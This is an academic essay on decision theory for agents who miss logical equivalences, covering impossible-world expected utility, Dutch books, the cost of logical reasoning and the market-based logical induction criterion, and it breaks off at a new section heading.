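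Their main axiom, *cancellation*, serves the same purpose as Savage's sure-thing principle. Consider two lists of programs, a₁, ..., aₙ and b₁, ..., bₙ. Suppose that at each atom, the programs in the two lists assign the same primitive choices the same number of times, in any order. If aᵢ is at least as good as bᵢ for every i from 1 to n−1, then bₙ must be at least as good as aₙ. The idea is that the two lists offer the same things overall, so neither can be better than the other.

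Let "win" be receiving £100 and "lose" be receiving nothing. Suppose one list contains "win" and "lose", and the other contains a bet on t, "if t then win else lose", and a bet against t, "if t then lose else win". Whether t is true or false, each list yields one win and one loss. So if winning outright is at least as good as betting on t, then betting against t must be at least as good as losing outright.

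Cancellation implies that preferences are transitive and that a preference between two programs doesn't depend on atoms where both assign the same choice. It is stronger than these two principles combined, since Blume and colleagues give a ranking of nine acts that satisfies both but violates cancellation. They prove that a complete ranking satisfies cancellation if and only if it has an expected utility representation with one probability function and one utility function. For incomplete rankings, they strengthen the axiom slightly and use a set of such functions.

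With standard interpretations, cancellation also makes the agent indifferent between any two programs that amount to the same table, such as "if t then a else b" and "if not not t then a else b". So far, the theory can model someone who misses the link between survivors and deaths, as in the cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues, but not someone who misses a logical equivalence.

To include her, Blume and colleagues allow *nonstandard* interpretations, in which a test can be true in any set of states, regardless of where its parts are true. They restrict the programs to a finite set of tests, T*. A *truth assignment* labels each test in T* true or false without regard to logic, and truth assignments replace atoms in the cancellation axiom. The theorems then hold with almost the same proofs. Because "t" and "not t" are now labeled separately, both or neither can be true in a state.

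The resulting agent makes mistakes about tests but never about programs. She always treats "if t then (if t then a else b) else c" as the same as "if t then a else c", however deeply the repeated test is nested in a longer program. This combination seems strange, since people who lose track of a formula usually lose track of nested conditions too. Blume and colleagues accept that some mistakes, such as failing to see that two lotteries give the same final chances, would require interpreting choices differently.

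### Two bets on equivalent formulas

Blume and colleagues illustrate a missed logical equivalence with two formulas, which we can call F and G:

F = not((not-t₁ and not-t₃) or (not-t₂ and not-t₃))

G = (t₁ and t₂) or t₃

Let t₁ be "Ann passed the theory test", t₂ "Ann passed the road test" and t₃ "Ann has a foreign licence". G is true if Ann passed both tests or has a foreign licence. F is false if she failed the theory test and has no foreign licence, or failed the road test and has no foreign licence. But these are also the only ways for G to be false, so the formulas are equivalent. Suppose that someone hasn't noticed this and has the following probabilities:

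| | Probability | £100 bet on F pays | £100 bet on G pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.4 | £100 | £100 |
| Only F true | 0.2 | £100 | nothing |
| Only G true | 0.1 | nothing | £100 |
| Neither true | 0.3 | nothing | nothing |

If her utility equals money, she values the bet on F at 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the bet on G at 0.5 × 100 = 50. These prices expose her to a sure loss, but she is maximising expected utility with an ordinary probability function. Only her states are unusual, because the two middle rows are impossible.

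Cancellation still limits her preferences somewhat. Together, a bet on F and a bet against F give one win and one loss in every row, and so do a bet on G and a bet against G. Since she prefers betting on F to betting on G, she must prefer betting against G to betting against F. This agrees with the table, where a bet against G is worth 50 and a bet against F is worth 40.

If a friend proves to her that F and G are equivalent, she can remove the impossible rows and scale up the other probabilities. The probability that both formulas are true becomes 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so both bets are now worth about 57.

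We couldn't have predicted the new value from the original prices alone. Let b be her probability that both formulas are true. Prices of 60 and 50 then require probabilities of 0.6 − b, 0.5 − b and b − 0.1 in the other rows, and both bets are worth 100 × b/(2b − 0.1) after the proof. Since b can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the new value can be anything from 100 down to about 56. If b is 0.1, for instance, she is certain that at least one formula is true, so the proof makes her certain of both.

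To find b, we could offer her "if F then (if G then win else lose) else lose", which pays only if both formulas are true. In our example, this bet is worth 40 to her. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly framing affects someone by the probability she gives to exactly one of two equivalent tests being true. That probability is 0.3 here, but the prices of 60 and 50 alone are compatible with anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

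Impossible worlds can also explain the driving school's customer if we use Jeffrey's desirabilities instead of bets. She gives each rule a probability of 0.2, values rule A at 10 and rule A* at 5, and values every tautology at 1. The following states produce these figures:

| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| School keeps both rules | 0.1 | 8 |
| School keeps only A | 0.1 | 12 |
| School keeps only A* | 0.1 | 2 |
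| School keeps neither | 0.7 | about −1.71 |

By the averaging rule, A is worth (0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 12)/0.2 = 10, A* is worth (0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 2)/0.2 = 5, and a tautology, which is true in all four states, is worth 1. The customer most wants a school that keeps A and breaks A*, because she imagines that it neither charges anyone for failing nor sells passes. Once she sees that a school can't keep only one of the rules, A and A* are both worth 8, and a tautology is worth −0.5, down from 1, because the proof rules out the kind of school she liked best.

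Before the proof, the averaging rule doesn't apply to "A or not-A*", because both parts are true in the state where the school keeps only A.

### Acts described by their results

In the theory of Blume, Easley and Halpern, sentences describe the conditions of a choice, but an act such as buying 100 shares is still a basic item with no internal structure. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) use sentences to describe the acts as well. For any formula F on a suitable list, do(F) is the act of making F true. For example, a government deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 is choosing between do("The minimum wage is $15") and do(true), which amounts to doing nothing.

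Such a description leaves out a lot, such as whether businesses would close or replace workers with machines. To fill in the details, Bjorndahl and Halpern borrow the *selection function*, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used for conditionals such as "If the minimum wage were $15, prices would be higher". It takes the current state and a formula and returns a state in which the formula is true, which we can think of as the closest such state to the current one. The agent calculates the expected utility of do(F) by averaging the utilities of the states it would lead to, weighting each by the probability of the current state that leads to it. Two people with the same probabilities and utilities can therefore disagree about a policy if they disagree about which state it would lead to.

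The theorist infers closeness from the agent's preferences. Let X and Y be complete descriptions of states. If the agent is indifferent between do(X or Y) and do(X) given the current state, then X counts as at least as close to that state as Y. When the agent knows the current state, making "X or Y" true is worth what the closer of the two is worth, whereas in Jeffrey's treatment, hearing that "X or Y" is true is worth an average of their values.

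Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that a complete ranking has a representation of this kind if it satisfies cancellation and three further axioms. The first requires that making a formula true changes nothing for the agent if it is already true, and the second requires closeness to be transitive. The third requires that if a formula F is equivalent to a disjunction, then for any complete description of the current state there is a disjunct D such that making D true is exactly as good as making F true, and exactly as good as making true any formula that D implies and that itself implies F.

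Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory of preferences over sentences can't represent different attitudes to logically equivalent formulas. The action do(F) leads to the closest state in which F is true, which depends only on the current state and the set of states in which F is true. If G is true in the same states, do(F) and do(G) lead to the same state from any starting point, so they have the same expected utility. Bjorndahl and Halpern mention that people might react differently to a requirement that every citizen receive at least $15 an hour and a requirement that every business owner pay at least $15 an hour. Their theory can represent this difference if the two requirements are separate primitive sentences.

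The axioms already imply this before we construct any states. F is equivalent to the disjunction "G or G", so by the axiom on disjunctions do(F) is exactly as good as do(G), whatever the current state. Cancellation then makes them equally good overall.

*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2023) extends the theory to plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and then phoning a friend if it is open. In this version, cancellation alone makes the agent treat equivalent formulas alike, because cancellation compares plans only after replacing each formula with the set of atoms in which it is true. Bjorndahl and Halpern say that cancellation is powerful but not particularly intuitive, and they hope to break it down into simpler principles.

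We could instead let the selection function depend on the wording. Suppose a minister can tell an official to bring about F or G. The official might respond to F, which mentions licences twice, by arranging a foreign licence for Ann, and to G by arranging driving lessons. The minister could then sensibly prefer one instruction even if he knew the formulas were equivalent. But he would expect the instructions to have different effects and value those effects in the ordinary way.

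### Bets on sentences

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, ask how an observer could discover which logical connections an agent misses. They use *syntactic bets*, each of which yields a given payoff, measured in utility, if at least one sentence in a given finite set is true.

An agent has *interpretation-dependent expected utility* if the theorist can find a set of states, a function t that gives each sentence the states in which the agent takes it to be true, and a function λ that measures how likely she thinks each set of states. She must then rank each bet, with payoff x and set of sentences Φ, by

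x · λ(t(Φ))

where t(Φ) contains every state in which at least one sentence in Φ is true. Nothing requires t to respect logic. It is *exact* if it gives equivalent sentences the same states, and *sound* if it also treats implication, "and" and "not" as logic requires.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that five axioms are necessary and sufficient for such a representation. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. All bets that pay zero must be equally good, and a higher payoff on the same sentences must be better unless the agent is indifferent to every payoff on them. Multiplying the payoffs of two bets by the same number must not reverse the preference between them, and no series of bets can become infinitely valuable compared with a fixed bet. A sixth axiom makes λ an ordinary probability function. None of the six axioms requires the agent to reason logically.

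The theory has been applied to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, whose participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Of these participants, 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first sentence implies the second. Suppose that, for bets with a payoff of 1, one participant assigns a value of 1/2 to a bet on "feminist", 1/4 to a bet on the conjunction, and 1/8 to a bet on "bank teller". She may be taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not feminist", and "feminist" to mean "feminist but not bank teller". Or she may understand "feminist" correctly but not see that the conjunction implies "bank teller".

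A bet that pays if either "feminist" or the conjunction is true can separate these explanations. If she reads in the tacit qualifications, she thinks the two sentences can't both be true, so she values the bet at 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If she understands "feminist" correctly, the conjunction adds no new way to win, so she values the bet at 1/2. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use this test to define when an agent perceives that G implies F. She does if adding G to the winning conditions of a bet that includes F never changes its value.

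In our earlier example, a £100 bet that pays if either F or G is true is worth 70, more than the 60 for F or the 50 for G. The agent therefore perceives neither that F implies G nor that G implies F. The agent's probability that both are true is 60% + 50% − 70% = 40%.

Many experiments use only bets on one sentence at a time. Two such bets can show that an agent is not a perfect logical reasoner if the sentences are equivalent. A perfect reasoner gives equivalent sentences F and G the same set of states, and λ has only one value for that set, so faulty probabilities alone can't explain prices of 60 and 50. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin claim that bets on single sentences can never rule out a perfect reasoner, because λ need not obey the laws of probability. That is plausible for Linda, where λ could give a set of states a higher number than a larger set that contains it, but it is false for equivalent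 sentences.

A contract that pays different amounts for F and not-F is ambiguous to an agent who thinks both could be true. Suppose that it pays £100 if F is true and £20 if not-F is true, and that she gives probability 0.5 to F alone, 0.3 to not-F alone and 0.2 to both. The contract is worth 76 to her if she expects £100 when both are true, and 60 if she expects £20. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin offer two rules for such cases. Under the first, she prefers one contract to another only if it is better however she resolves such ambiguities, so she can't rank this contract against a sure £70. Under the second, she values each contract by its worst reading, so this one is worth 60. Writing contracts as programs avoids the ambiguity but makes the order of the conditions matter. "If F then £100 else £20" is worth 76 to her, while "if not-F then £20 else £100" is worth 60.

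### Weak constraints and many representations

Expected utility with impossible worlds can represent a great many agents, perhaps too many. If an agent prices a £100 bet on each sentence in a finite list, at any amounts from £0 to £100, some probability function on truth assignments will fit her prices. For example, the theorist can treat the sentences as independent and give a sentence priced at £60 a probability of 0.6. An agent could therefore price a bet on "It rains and it doesn't" at £90 and a bet on "It rains or it doesn't" at £10, and still be represented as maximising expected utility. Only her choices between other kinds of program, such as bets for and against the same sentence, could rule this out.

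A theorist can add constraints by assuming that the agent recognises some simple implications, such as the implication from "A and B" to A. But it is hard to decide how much to assume she recognises. If she recognises every short step in a logical system and can chain any number of them, she recognises every theorem. If she can take only a few steps, she is like the student who runs out of time between the axioms and the theorem, whom Lipman's theory excludes.

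Preferences also reveal little about the agent's probabilities and utilities. In an example from Blume and colleagues, she ranks a first, "if t then a else b" second, "if t then b else a" third and b last. This ranking fits any probability for t above one half, combined with any utilities that put the outcome of a above the outcome of b. So she might think t barely more likely than not, or be nearly certain of it. Savage gets a unique probability function by making his agent rank infinitely many acts, but a finite set of programs doesn't provide enough comparisons. The theorist can also choose the set of outcomes. Blume and colleagues conclude that beliefs and utilities make sense in such a problem only if something outside the theory justifies that choice. In the example of the two bets, we could calculate probabilities from prices only because we assumed that the outcomes were sums of money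 and that utility equaled money.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin obtain some uniqueness by requiring a *faithful* interpretation, in which every state for G is also a state for F exactly when the agent perceives that G implies F. They prove that one always exists. A faithful interpretation determines which implications she perceives, but several sets of states can still be possible.

The number of states is another problem. Three primitive tests give eight atoms, however many compound sentences we build from them. But if T* contains t₁, t₂, t₃, F and G, there are 32 truth assignments, of which only eight are logically possible. Each new sentence doubles the total, so 30 sentences give more than a billion. An agent who had to store a probability for every truth assignment would be better off checking whether F and G are equivalent, which takes a truth table with eight rows. Lipman replies to this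 kind of objection that the representation only describes the agent's preferences, so it makes no sense to ask how she could carry out the calculation. This is a good answer for an economist who wants to describe people's choices, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an agent to choose by this calculation.

These theories still attach utility to outcomes or states, so they can explain differences in value only by differences in belief. This is their most important limitation as accounts of preferences over sentences. The person who values one bet at 60 and the other at 50 wants the same £100 from each, and she differs from a perfect reasoner only in how likely she thinks she is to get it. Suppose someone else has followed the proof that F and G are equivalent and still values the bets at 60 and 50. Her choices may be the same, so a theorist could represent her with the same table of probabilities.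 But this would misdescribe her as giving probability 0.3 to cases she knows are impossible. To represent her correctly, a theory would have to attach some value to the sentences themselves.

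## Exploitation, and the cost of recognising equivalence

Someone who hasn't noticed that the formulas F and G are equivalent might pay £60 for a £100 bet on F and sell a £100 bet on G for £50. If both formulas are true, she collects £100 on the first bet and pays out £100 on the second. If both are false, neither bet pays anything. These are the only possible cases, and she loses £10 in both. Philosophers call a set of trades that loses money whatever happens a *Dutch book*.

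She doesn't foresee the loss because she gives probability 0.2 to F alone being true and 0.1 to G alone being true. She would gain £90 in the first of these impossible cases, lose £110 in the second, and lose £10 otherwise, so she expects 0.2 × 90 − 0.1 × 110 − 0.7 × 10 = 0 from the two trades. A bookmaker can make the trades attractive to her by selling her the bet on F for £59 and paying her £51 for the bet on G. She then expects to gain £2, but she is certain to lose £8.

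A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows exactly which prices allow a sure loss, and Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, applies it to agents who miss logical facts. We can plot her probabilities as a point in a square, with F along the bottom and G up the side. Each corner stands for one combination of truth and falsity. If we count all four corners as possible, no point in the square allows a sure loss. If we count only the two corners where F and G agree, she avoids a sure loss only if her point lies on the diagonal between them, and 0.6 for F and 0.5 for G does not. If she has recognised that F implies G but not that G implies F, only the corner where F is true and G is false disappears. The remaining triangle contains the points where F is no more probable than G. Her point lies outside it, so her prices would lose money in every case she allows.

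A similar argument doesn't involve money. Joyce measured how far an agent's probabilities are from the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. On one standard measure, the sum of the squared distances, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.41 if both formulas are true and 0.61 if both are false. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.55 are slightly closer to the truth in both cases, scoring 0.405 and 0.605. But if F alone could be true, 0.6 and 0.5 would be closer in that case, scoring 0.41 against 0.505. Both arguments therefore depend on which cases we count as possible.

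### Paying for a change of words

An outright difference is harder to exploit. Suppose the driving school's customer has followed the proof and still values rule A at 10 and rule A* at 5. She has a contract that binds the school to A*, and a trader offers to exchange it for one that binds the school to A. She would pay up to 5, although she knows that the school's obligations will stay the same. If she pays 1, only the wording of her contract changes. The trader can't repeat the offer, because she now has the rule she prefers.

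Ranking A above A* is not enough for a *money pump*, the standard argument against cyclical preferences, because it involves no cycle. By contrast, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples will pay a penny each time to exchange her fruit for one she prefers. After three exchanges she has her first fruit back and threepence less, and the trader can start again.

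The trader can start again with the customer only if she accepts a free redescription of the contract. He points out, and she can't deny, that a contract binding the school to A also binds it to A*. If she then values the contract at 5, she will pay another 1 to have it described as A again. After five rounds she has spent 5 and has the contract she started with.

She could refuse to let the description change unless someone pays her. But then she seems to own a contract with a label attached, and contracts with different labels are different outcomes, as the two headstones were. If the label doesn't stay attached, the value of her contract depends on how someone last described it, and anyone can redescribe it for free. A defender of outright differences therefore has to say what fixes the description under which a person owns something.

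Bermúdez's quasi-cyclical preferences are more exposed to exploitation, because another option ranks between the two descriptions of abstaining. His drinker prefers having resisted temptation to having another drink, and prefers the drink to having a clear head in the morning. A friend charges her £1 to take the glass away, reminds her that all she has gained is a clear head, and charges another £1 to give the glass back. Each payment buys a real change, but she ends up with the same drink and £2 less. The friend still has to redescribe abstaining between the two trades. The drinker could foresee this and refuse the first offer, but then she wouldn't be acting on her preference for having resisted temptation over having the drink.

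Someone who knows that F and G are equivalent and still values the bets at £60 and £50 can also defend herself by considering both trades together, seeing that they cost her £10, and refusing them. The sure-loss argument assumes that an agent who should accept each trade should accept all of them, and she can deny this. But this defence protects her only while she keeps track of her trades, because the bookmaker can make his two offers months apart.

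### What a sure loss proves

A bookmaker who has seen Ann's results can also take money from the customer, by selling her a £60 bet that he knows will lose. That wouldn't make £60 an irrational price for someone who hadn't seen the results. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that we should treat ignorance of logic similarly. As *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) describes his proposal, you have to be certain of a logical truth only if you know that it is one, and you have to give "X or Y" the sum of the probabilities of X and Y only if you know that they exclude each other. On this view, the bookmaker who sees that F and G are equivalent wins because he knows more than his customer.

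The obvious reply is that he doesn't need to know anything about Ann. He can plan his trades from the customer's prices and a truth table, and he will make £10 whatever licences Ann has. The customer could have worked this out too, without learning any new facts. This distinguishes logical ignorance from ignorance of fact, but perhaps less sharply than it seems. Someone who doesn't know that George Orwell was Eric Blair might price a bet on "Orwell wrote the letter" at £60 and a bet on "Blair wrote the letter" at £50. She also loses £10 in every possible world, but no amount of thought would have saved her, because she lacked a historical fact. So a loss in every possible world is not enough to show that someone has reasoned badly.

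Pettigrew concludes that a choice is irrational if some alternative does better in every world that is *personally possible* for the agent, meaning every world she hasn't ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. The person who prices F above G passes this test, as does the reader who hasn't heard of Blair.

A standard this lenient may be impossible to violate. Dogramaci raises the problem for a related theory by Robbie Williams, which uses the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of one half, snow one half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. If she thinks rain and snow can't both happen, she has made a mistake. But we can always interpret her as thinking that both might happen, which makes her probabilities coherent. Dogramaci thinks we would never have a reason to choose the less charitable interpretation.

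Pettigrew answers that ruling out a world and setting a probability are separate processes, so one can succeed when the other fails. He has taught logic for years and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". If some lapse left him only 50% confident of this, he would be irrational, because he long ago ruled out the worlds where it fails. This seems right, but the judgement relies on knowing what he has proved. An economist who infers an agent's states from her preferences, as Lipman does, has no independent record of the agent's reasoning, and so could not tell whether the agent had suffered a lapse or had never ruled out those worlds.

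### Logical omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers accept that ordinary people can't know all of logic but hold that a perfectly rational person would. Declan Smithies defended this view in 2015 as the *Asymmetry Thesis*, on which rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical matters. Dogramaci reports Smithies's argument and an earlier one by David Christensen. In Christensen's example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near a grizzly cub, but not that she is in danger. Cherry shares only the first belief, and she isn't confident that Kelly is in danger either. Plainly, only Kelly has made a mistake. Christensen thinks that someone who avoided every mistake of this kind would be logically omniscient.

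Dogramaci replies that Kelly has to draw the conclusion because it is simple and because she ought to care whether she is in danger. He follows Gilbert Harman, who argued that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. For example, someone who believes that birds fly shouldn't bother to infer that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. Smithies argues that the logical facts themselves justify everyone in believing every logical truth, and that an ideally rational person believes whatever she has justification to believe. Dogramaci thinks that such a justification would permit her to believe these truths but not require her to.

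Dogramaci makes a similar point about chess. Christensen had compared the ideally rational thinker to an ideal chess player, whose standard we understand even though no human can meet it. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move, whereas a thinker can decline to form an opinion. This reply works well for beliefs that nobody needs, but less well for preferences, because someone who has to accept or refuse a bet on F must choose, just as a chess player must move.

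A more moderate defence keeps the ideal and measures how far people fall short of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* attributes this approach to the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who introduced an index of incoherence. Such an approach can treat prices of £56 and £55 for the two bets as a smaller fault than prices of £60 and £50, since the sure loss is £1 instead of £10. But it doesn't determine how much effort a person should spend reducing the fault.

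### How hard equivalence is to check

That effort can be very large. The obvious way to check whether two formulas of propositional logic are equivalent is to write out a truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows for n variables. F and G have three variables, so their table has eight rows, but a table for 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 18 minutes for 40 variables and more than 36 years for 60.

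Cleverer methods often do much better, and programs can settle many practical problems with thousands of variables. But nobody has found a method that is fast for every pair of formulas, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem is *coNP-complete*. If two formulas aren't equivalent, a single row of the truth table where they differ proves it, and anyone can check that row quickly. If they are equivalent, nobody knows of a proof that is always comparably short. "Complete" means that a fast general method would also provide fast methods for every other problem in a large class.

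Equivalence is harder to recognise in first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every pair of first-order sentences, whether they are equivalent. A program that lists all the proofs one after another will eventually find a proof of equivalence if the sentences are equivalent, but it may search forever if they aren't. The two leaflet rules are an easy case, but no increase in speed or memory would let a computer decide every case.

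A bookmaker also has to know that two sentences are equivalent before he can plan a sure profit, but he may be able to exploit even a difficult equivalence by choosing the question himself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. Few people could find the answer, 181 and 457, in time, but anyone could have set the problem by multiplying the two numbers. Similarly, a bookmaker can rewrite a formula in a thousand simple steps that each preserve equivalence, then offer bets on the first and last versions. The steps give him a proof, while his customer may face a long search. It may therefore be too demanding to require that nobody can ever take money from an agent. The logical induction criterion, for example, requires only that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited gains from the agent's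 prices while risking a limited amount.

### Paying for thought

Savage objected to his own theory that it ignores the cost of thinking. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, she must compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize is worth. Savage wanted the theory to allow for this cost, but he suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the published article misprints the passage, but Hacking reported it in the same year.

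In reply, the statistician I. J. Good suggested replacing the digit with an accomplice who knows it. You can coherently be uncertain about what the accomplice will tell you, even though the digit itself could not have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this changes what you are uncertain about, which seems fair, since the person in Savage's example wants to know about pi.

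Good also proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a later choice, and raises it if the information might change what you choose. Suppose a ticket costs £8 and pays £100 if the digit is 7, and you give that a probability of one in ten. If you buy it without computing the digit, you expect to gain 0.1 × 100 − 8 = £2. If you compute the digit first, you will buy the ticket only if it wins, so you expect to gain 0.1 × 92 = £9.20. The computation is therefore worth £7.20 to you. Hacking saw that the theorem could apply to logic, and Pettigrew uses it to say when logical ignorance is a fault. On his account, you should work something out if the expected gain exceeds the cost. He adds that Savage evidently knew the theorem by 1954.

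We can apply this test to the bookmaker's improved offer, with F at £59 and G at £51. Suppose the customer can pay to find out whether the two formulas agree in truth value. Without the answer, she accepts both trades and expects to gain £2. If she learned that the formulas agree, to which she gives a probability of 0.7, she would refuse the trades and avoid a loss of £8. The answer is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 = £5.60 to her. Most people would charge less than that to fill in the eight rows of the truth table, so by her own standards she should have checked.

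If she has opinions only about F and G separately, the test is less decisive, because her probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 fit any probability of agreement from 0.1 to 0.9. The answer could therefore be worth anything from 80p to £7.20. Pettigrew holds that she has to check when checking is worthwhile on every set of probabilities that fits her opinions. If the truth table costs her £2 of effort, we can't say that she has to, because the answer might be worth only 80p.

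Deciding whether to think also takes thought. She had to compare several expected values to find out that the truth table was worth £5.60. Lipman notes that models in which agents choose their own computations seem to lead to an infinite regress for this reason. In practice, a person can stop the regress with a habit, such as checking short formulas and avoiding large bets on long ones. The habit may be good even if she never calculates its value.

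If thinking uses no resources, the test requires an agent to do all the reasoning that could improve her choices. A version of Good's theorem for accuracy also requires all the reasoning that could change her probabilities. Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient but need not know every empirical fact, because collecting evidence still uses resources. He thereby recovers Smithies's asymmetry, but only for agents without limits. No computer can decide every question in first-order logic, so speeding up an agent that people can build would not make it logically omniscient.

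### When the proof comes late

If the customer bought at £60 and sold at £50 before anyone showed her the equivalence, she has lost £10. The proof lets her recognise the loss but doesn't reverse it. From then on, it affects what she should pay. With her original probabilities, both bets are now worth about £57, as in the earlier calculation.

The figure comes from her probabilities for the combinations of F and G. Dogramaci gives a rule that doesn't use them. If you can know that one sentence implies another but are less confident of the second than of the first, you have to raise your confidence in the second or lower it in the first. For equivalent sentences, the rule makes the two confidence levels equal but doesn't determine what they should be.

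Pettigrew's account of learning does not allow her to split the difference and value both bets at £55, even if she has opinions only about F and G separately. He requires that some assignment of probabilities to her states yield both her present opinions and, once she removes the states she has ruled out, the opinions she plans to adopt. As shown above, her present prices allow no new price below about £56.

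If she plans to use £55 anyway, a bookmaker can make her lose in all four of her states. He first sells her eleven £100 bets on F at £60 each and nine on G at £50 each, for a total of £1,110. If she learns that the formulas agree, he buys back ten bets on each at £55, for £1,100. Her remaining bet on F cancels the one she owes on G, so she loses £10. If only F is true, her eleven bets pay £1,100 and she loses £10. If only G is true, her nine bets pay £900 and she loses £210.

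No comparable rule exists for outright differences. The customer who values A at 10 and A* at 5 after the proof has no impossible cases to delete. If she decides that the difference is arbitrary and wants a single value, she could keep 10, keep 5 or settle on 7.5. Any of these would stop the trader from charging her for a change of words, but they could lead to different choices. She would turn down a rival school worth 7 if she kept 10 and choose it if she kept 5. If she thought that one wording had misled her about how the school would behave, she would have a reason to drop that wording's value, but the difference would then have been belief-based.

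If a person moves her values for two sentences to their midpoint whenever she learns the sentences are equivalent, her final values can depend on the order in which she learns the equivalences. Suppose she values three equivalent sentences at 10, 5 and 0. If she first learns that the top two are equivalent, she values both at 7.5, and when she later learns about the third, she values all three at 3.75. If she first learns about the bottom two, she values both at 2.5 and later all three at 6.25. She could instead average all the original values at once, which gives 5, but every sentence has infinitely many equivalents, and someone could shift the average by pointing out more of them. Keeping the highest value would make the order irrelevant, but a salesman could then raise the value of anything by finding a more flattering description of it. Keeping the lowest would let a critic reduce the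 value of anything by finding a less flattering one.

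## Logical uncertainty and the value of unproved sentences

The merging rules above take a person's two values as given. If the values differ because of her beliefs, she needs no such rule, because a proof changes her beliefs and the new beliefs determine the new values. But we then need a theory of logical uncertainty to determine what probabilities she should give to sentences she has neither proved nor disproved.

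Suppose a delivery driver has 20 addresses and a table of the distances between them. She will drive the shortest round that visits them all. The table determines which round that is, but there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and she hasn't worked out the answer. Let F be "The shortest round avoids the bridge" and G be "The shortest round ends at the school", with the table written into both sentences. Suppose F and G are equivalent by arithmetic, though nobody has proved it. The driver wants to finish early, and in her experience rounds that avoid the bridge are quick. She may then hope for F more than for G, although she doesn't care about the bridge or the school for their own sake.

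### Earlier proposals

Ordinary probability theory can't represent her uncertainty, for the same reason it can't give a remote digit of pi a one in ten chance of being 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to 1950, when I. J. Good proposed a weaker kind of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. Good dropped the requirement that probabilities respect every implication at all times, so a reasoner's probabilities may change just from thinking for longer. Hacking made a similar proposal in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the requirement until someone finds a proof leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

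The philosopher Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, yet this observation counted as strong evidence for general relativity once Einstein showed that his theory explained it. Physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the observation. Garber treated "The theory implies the observation" as an additional simple sentence that could have a probability below 1. He no longer assumed that people know all such implications, but he still assumed that they know all of propositional logic. His account therefore covers the driver but not someone who misses an equivalence that a truth table would reveal.

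In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman had each assignment of probabilities cover only a limited set of sentences. The probabilities had to respect only those implications that could be proved using only sentences in that set. He gave up a single probability function for the whole language, and someone who considers more sentences may have to revise her probabilities for the original ones.

### Daily prices and the traders who test them

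Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to every sentence of a language and sets a standard for how those probabilities should develop as proofs accumulate. It treats the probabilities as market prices. On each day n, every sentence F has a price Pₙ(F) between 0 and 1. A share in F is worth $1 if F is true and nothing if F is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Meanwhile, a *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n it might have published, for instance, every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

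A *trader* is a rule that decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including today's. One simple trader compares A with "not not A", buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and trades more shares when the price difference is larger. If a trader did the same with the driver's sentences when F cost 50 cents and G cost 40, it would buy a tenth of a share in G for 4 cents and sell a tenth of a share in F for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel because F and G are equivalent, which leaves a profit of one cent.

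Traders must be *efficiently computable*, which means the time needed to work out the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Their orders must also change continuously with the prices. This second restriction is needed because of sentences like "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", which is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at any other price. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at every price. A continuous trader has to reduce its orders gradually as it changes from buying to selling, so there is some price at which it doesn't trade. If a new sentence of this kind appears every day, its price in a market that satisfies the criterion described below approaches 50 cents.

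To assess a trader on day n, we consider every assignment of truth and falsity to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. The trader *exploits* the market if its losses have a limit over all days and all such assignments, but its gains have none. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. Someone who buys a share every day may appear to be losing money until the theorem is published, but from then on she gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten shares in X at 20 cents and ten in Y at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process publishes "X or Y", the shares are worth at least $10 in total, even if neither X nor Y has a proof.

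A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A bookmaker may still take £10 from such a market even a thousand times.

### How a program can set the prices

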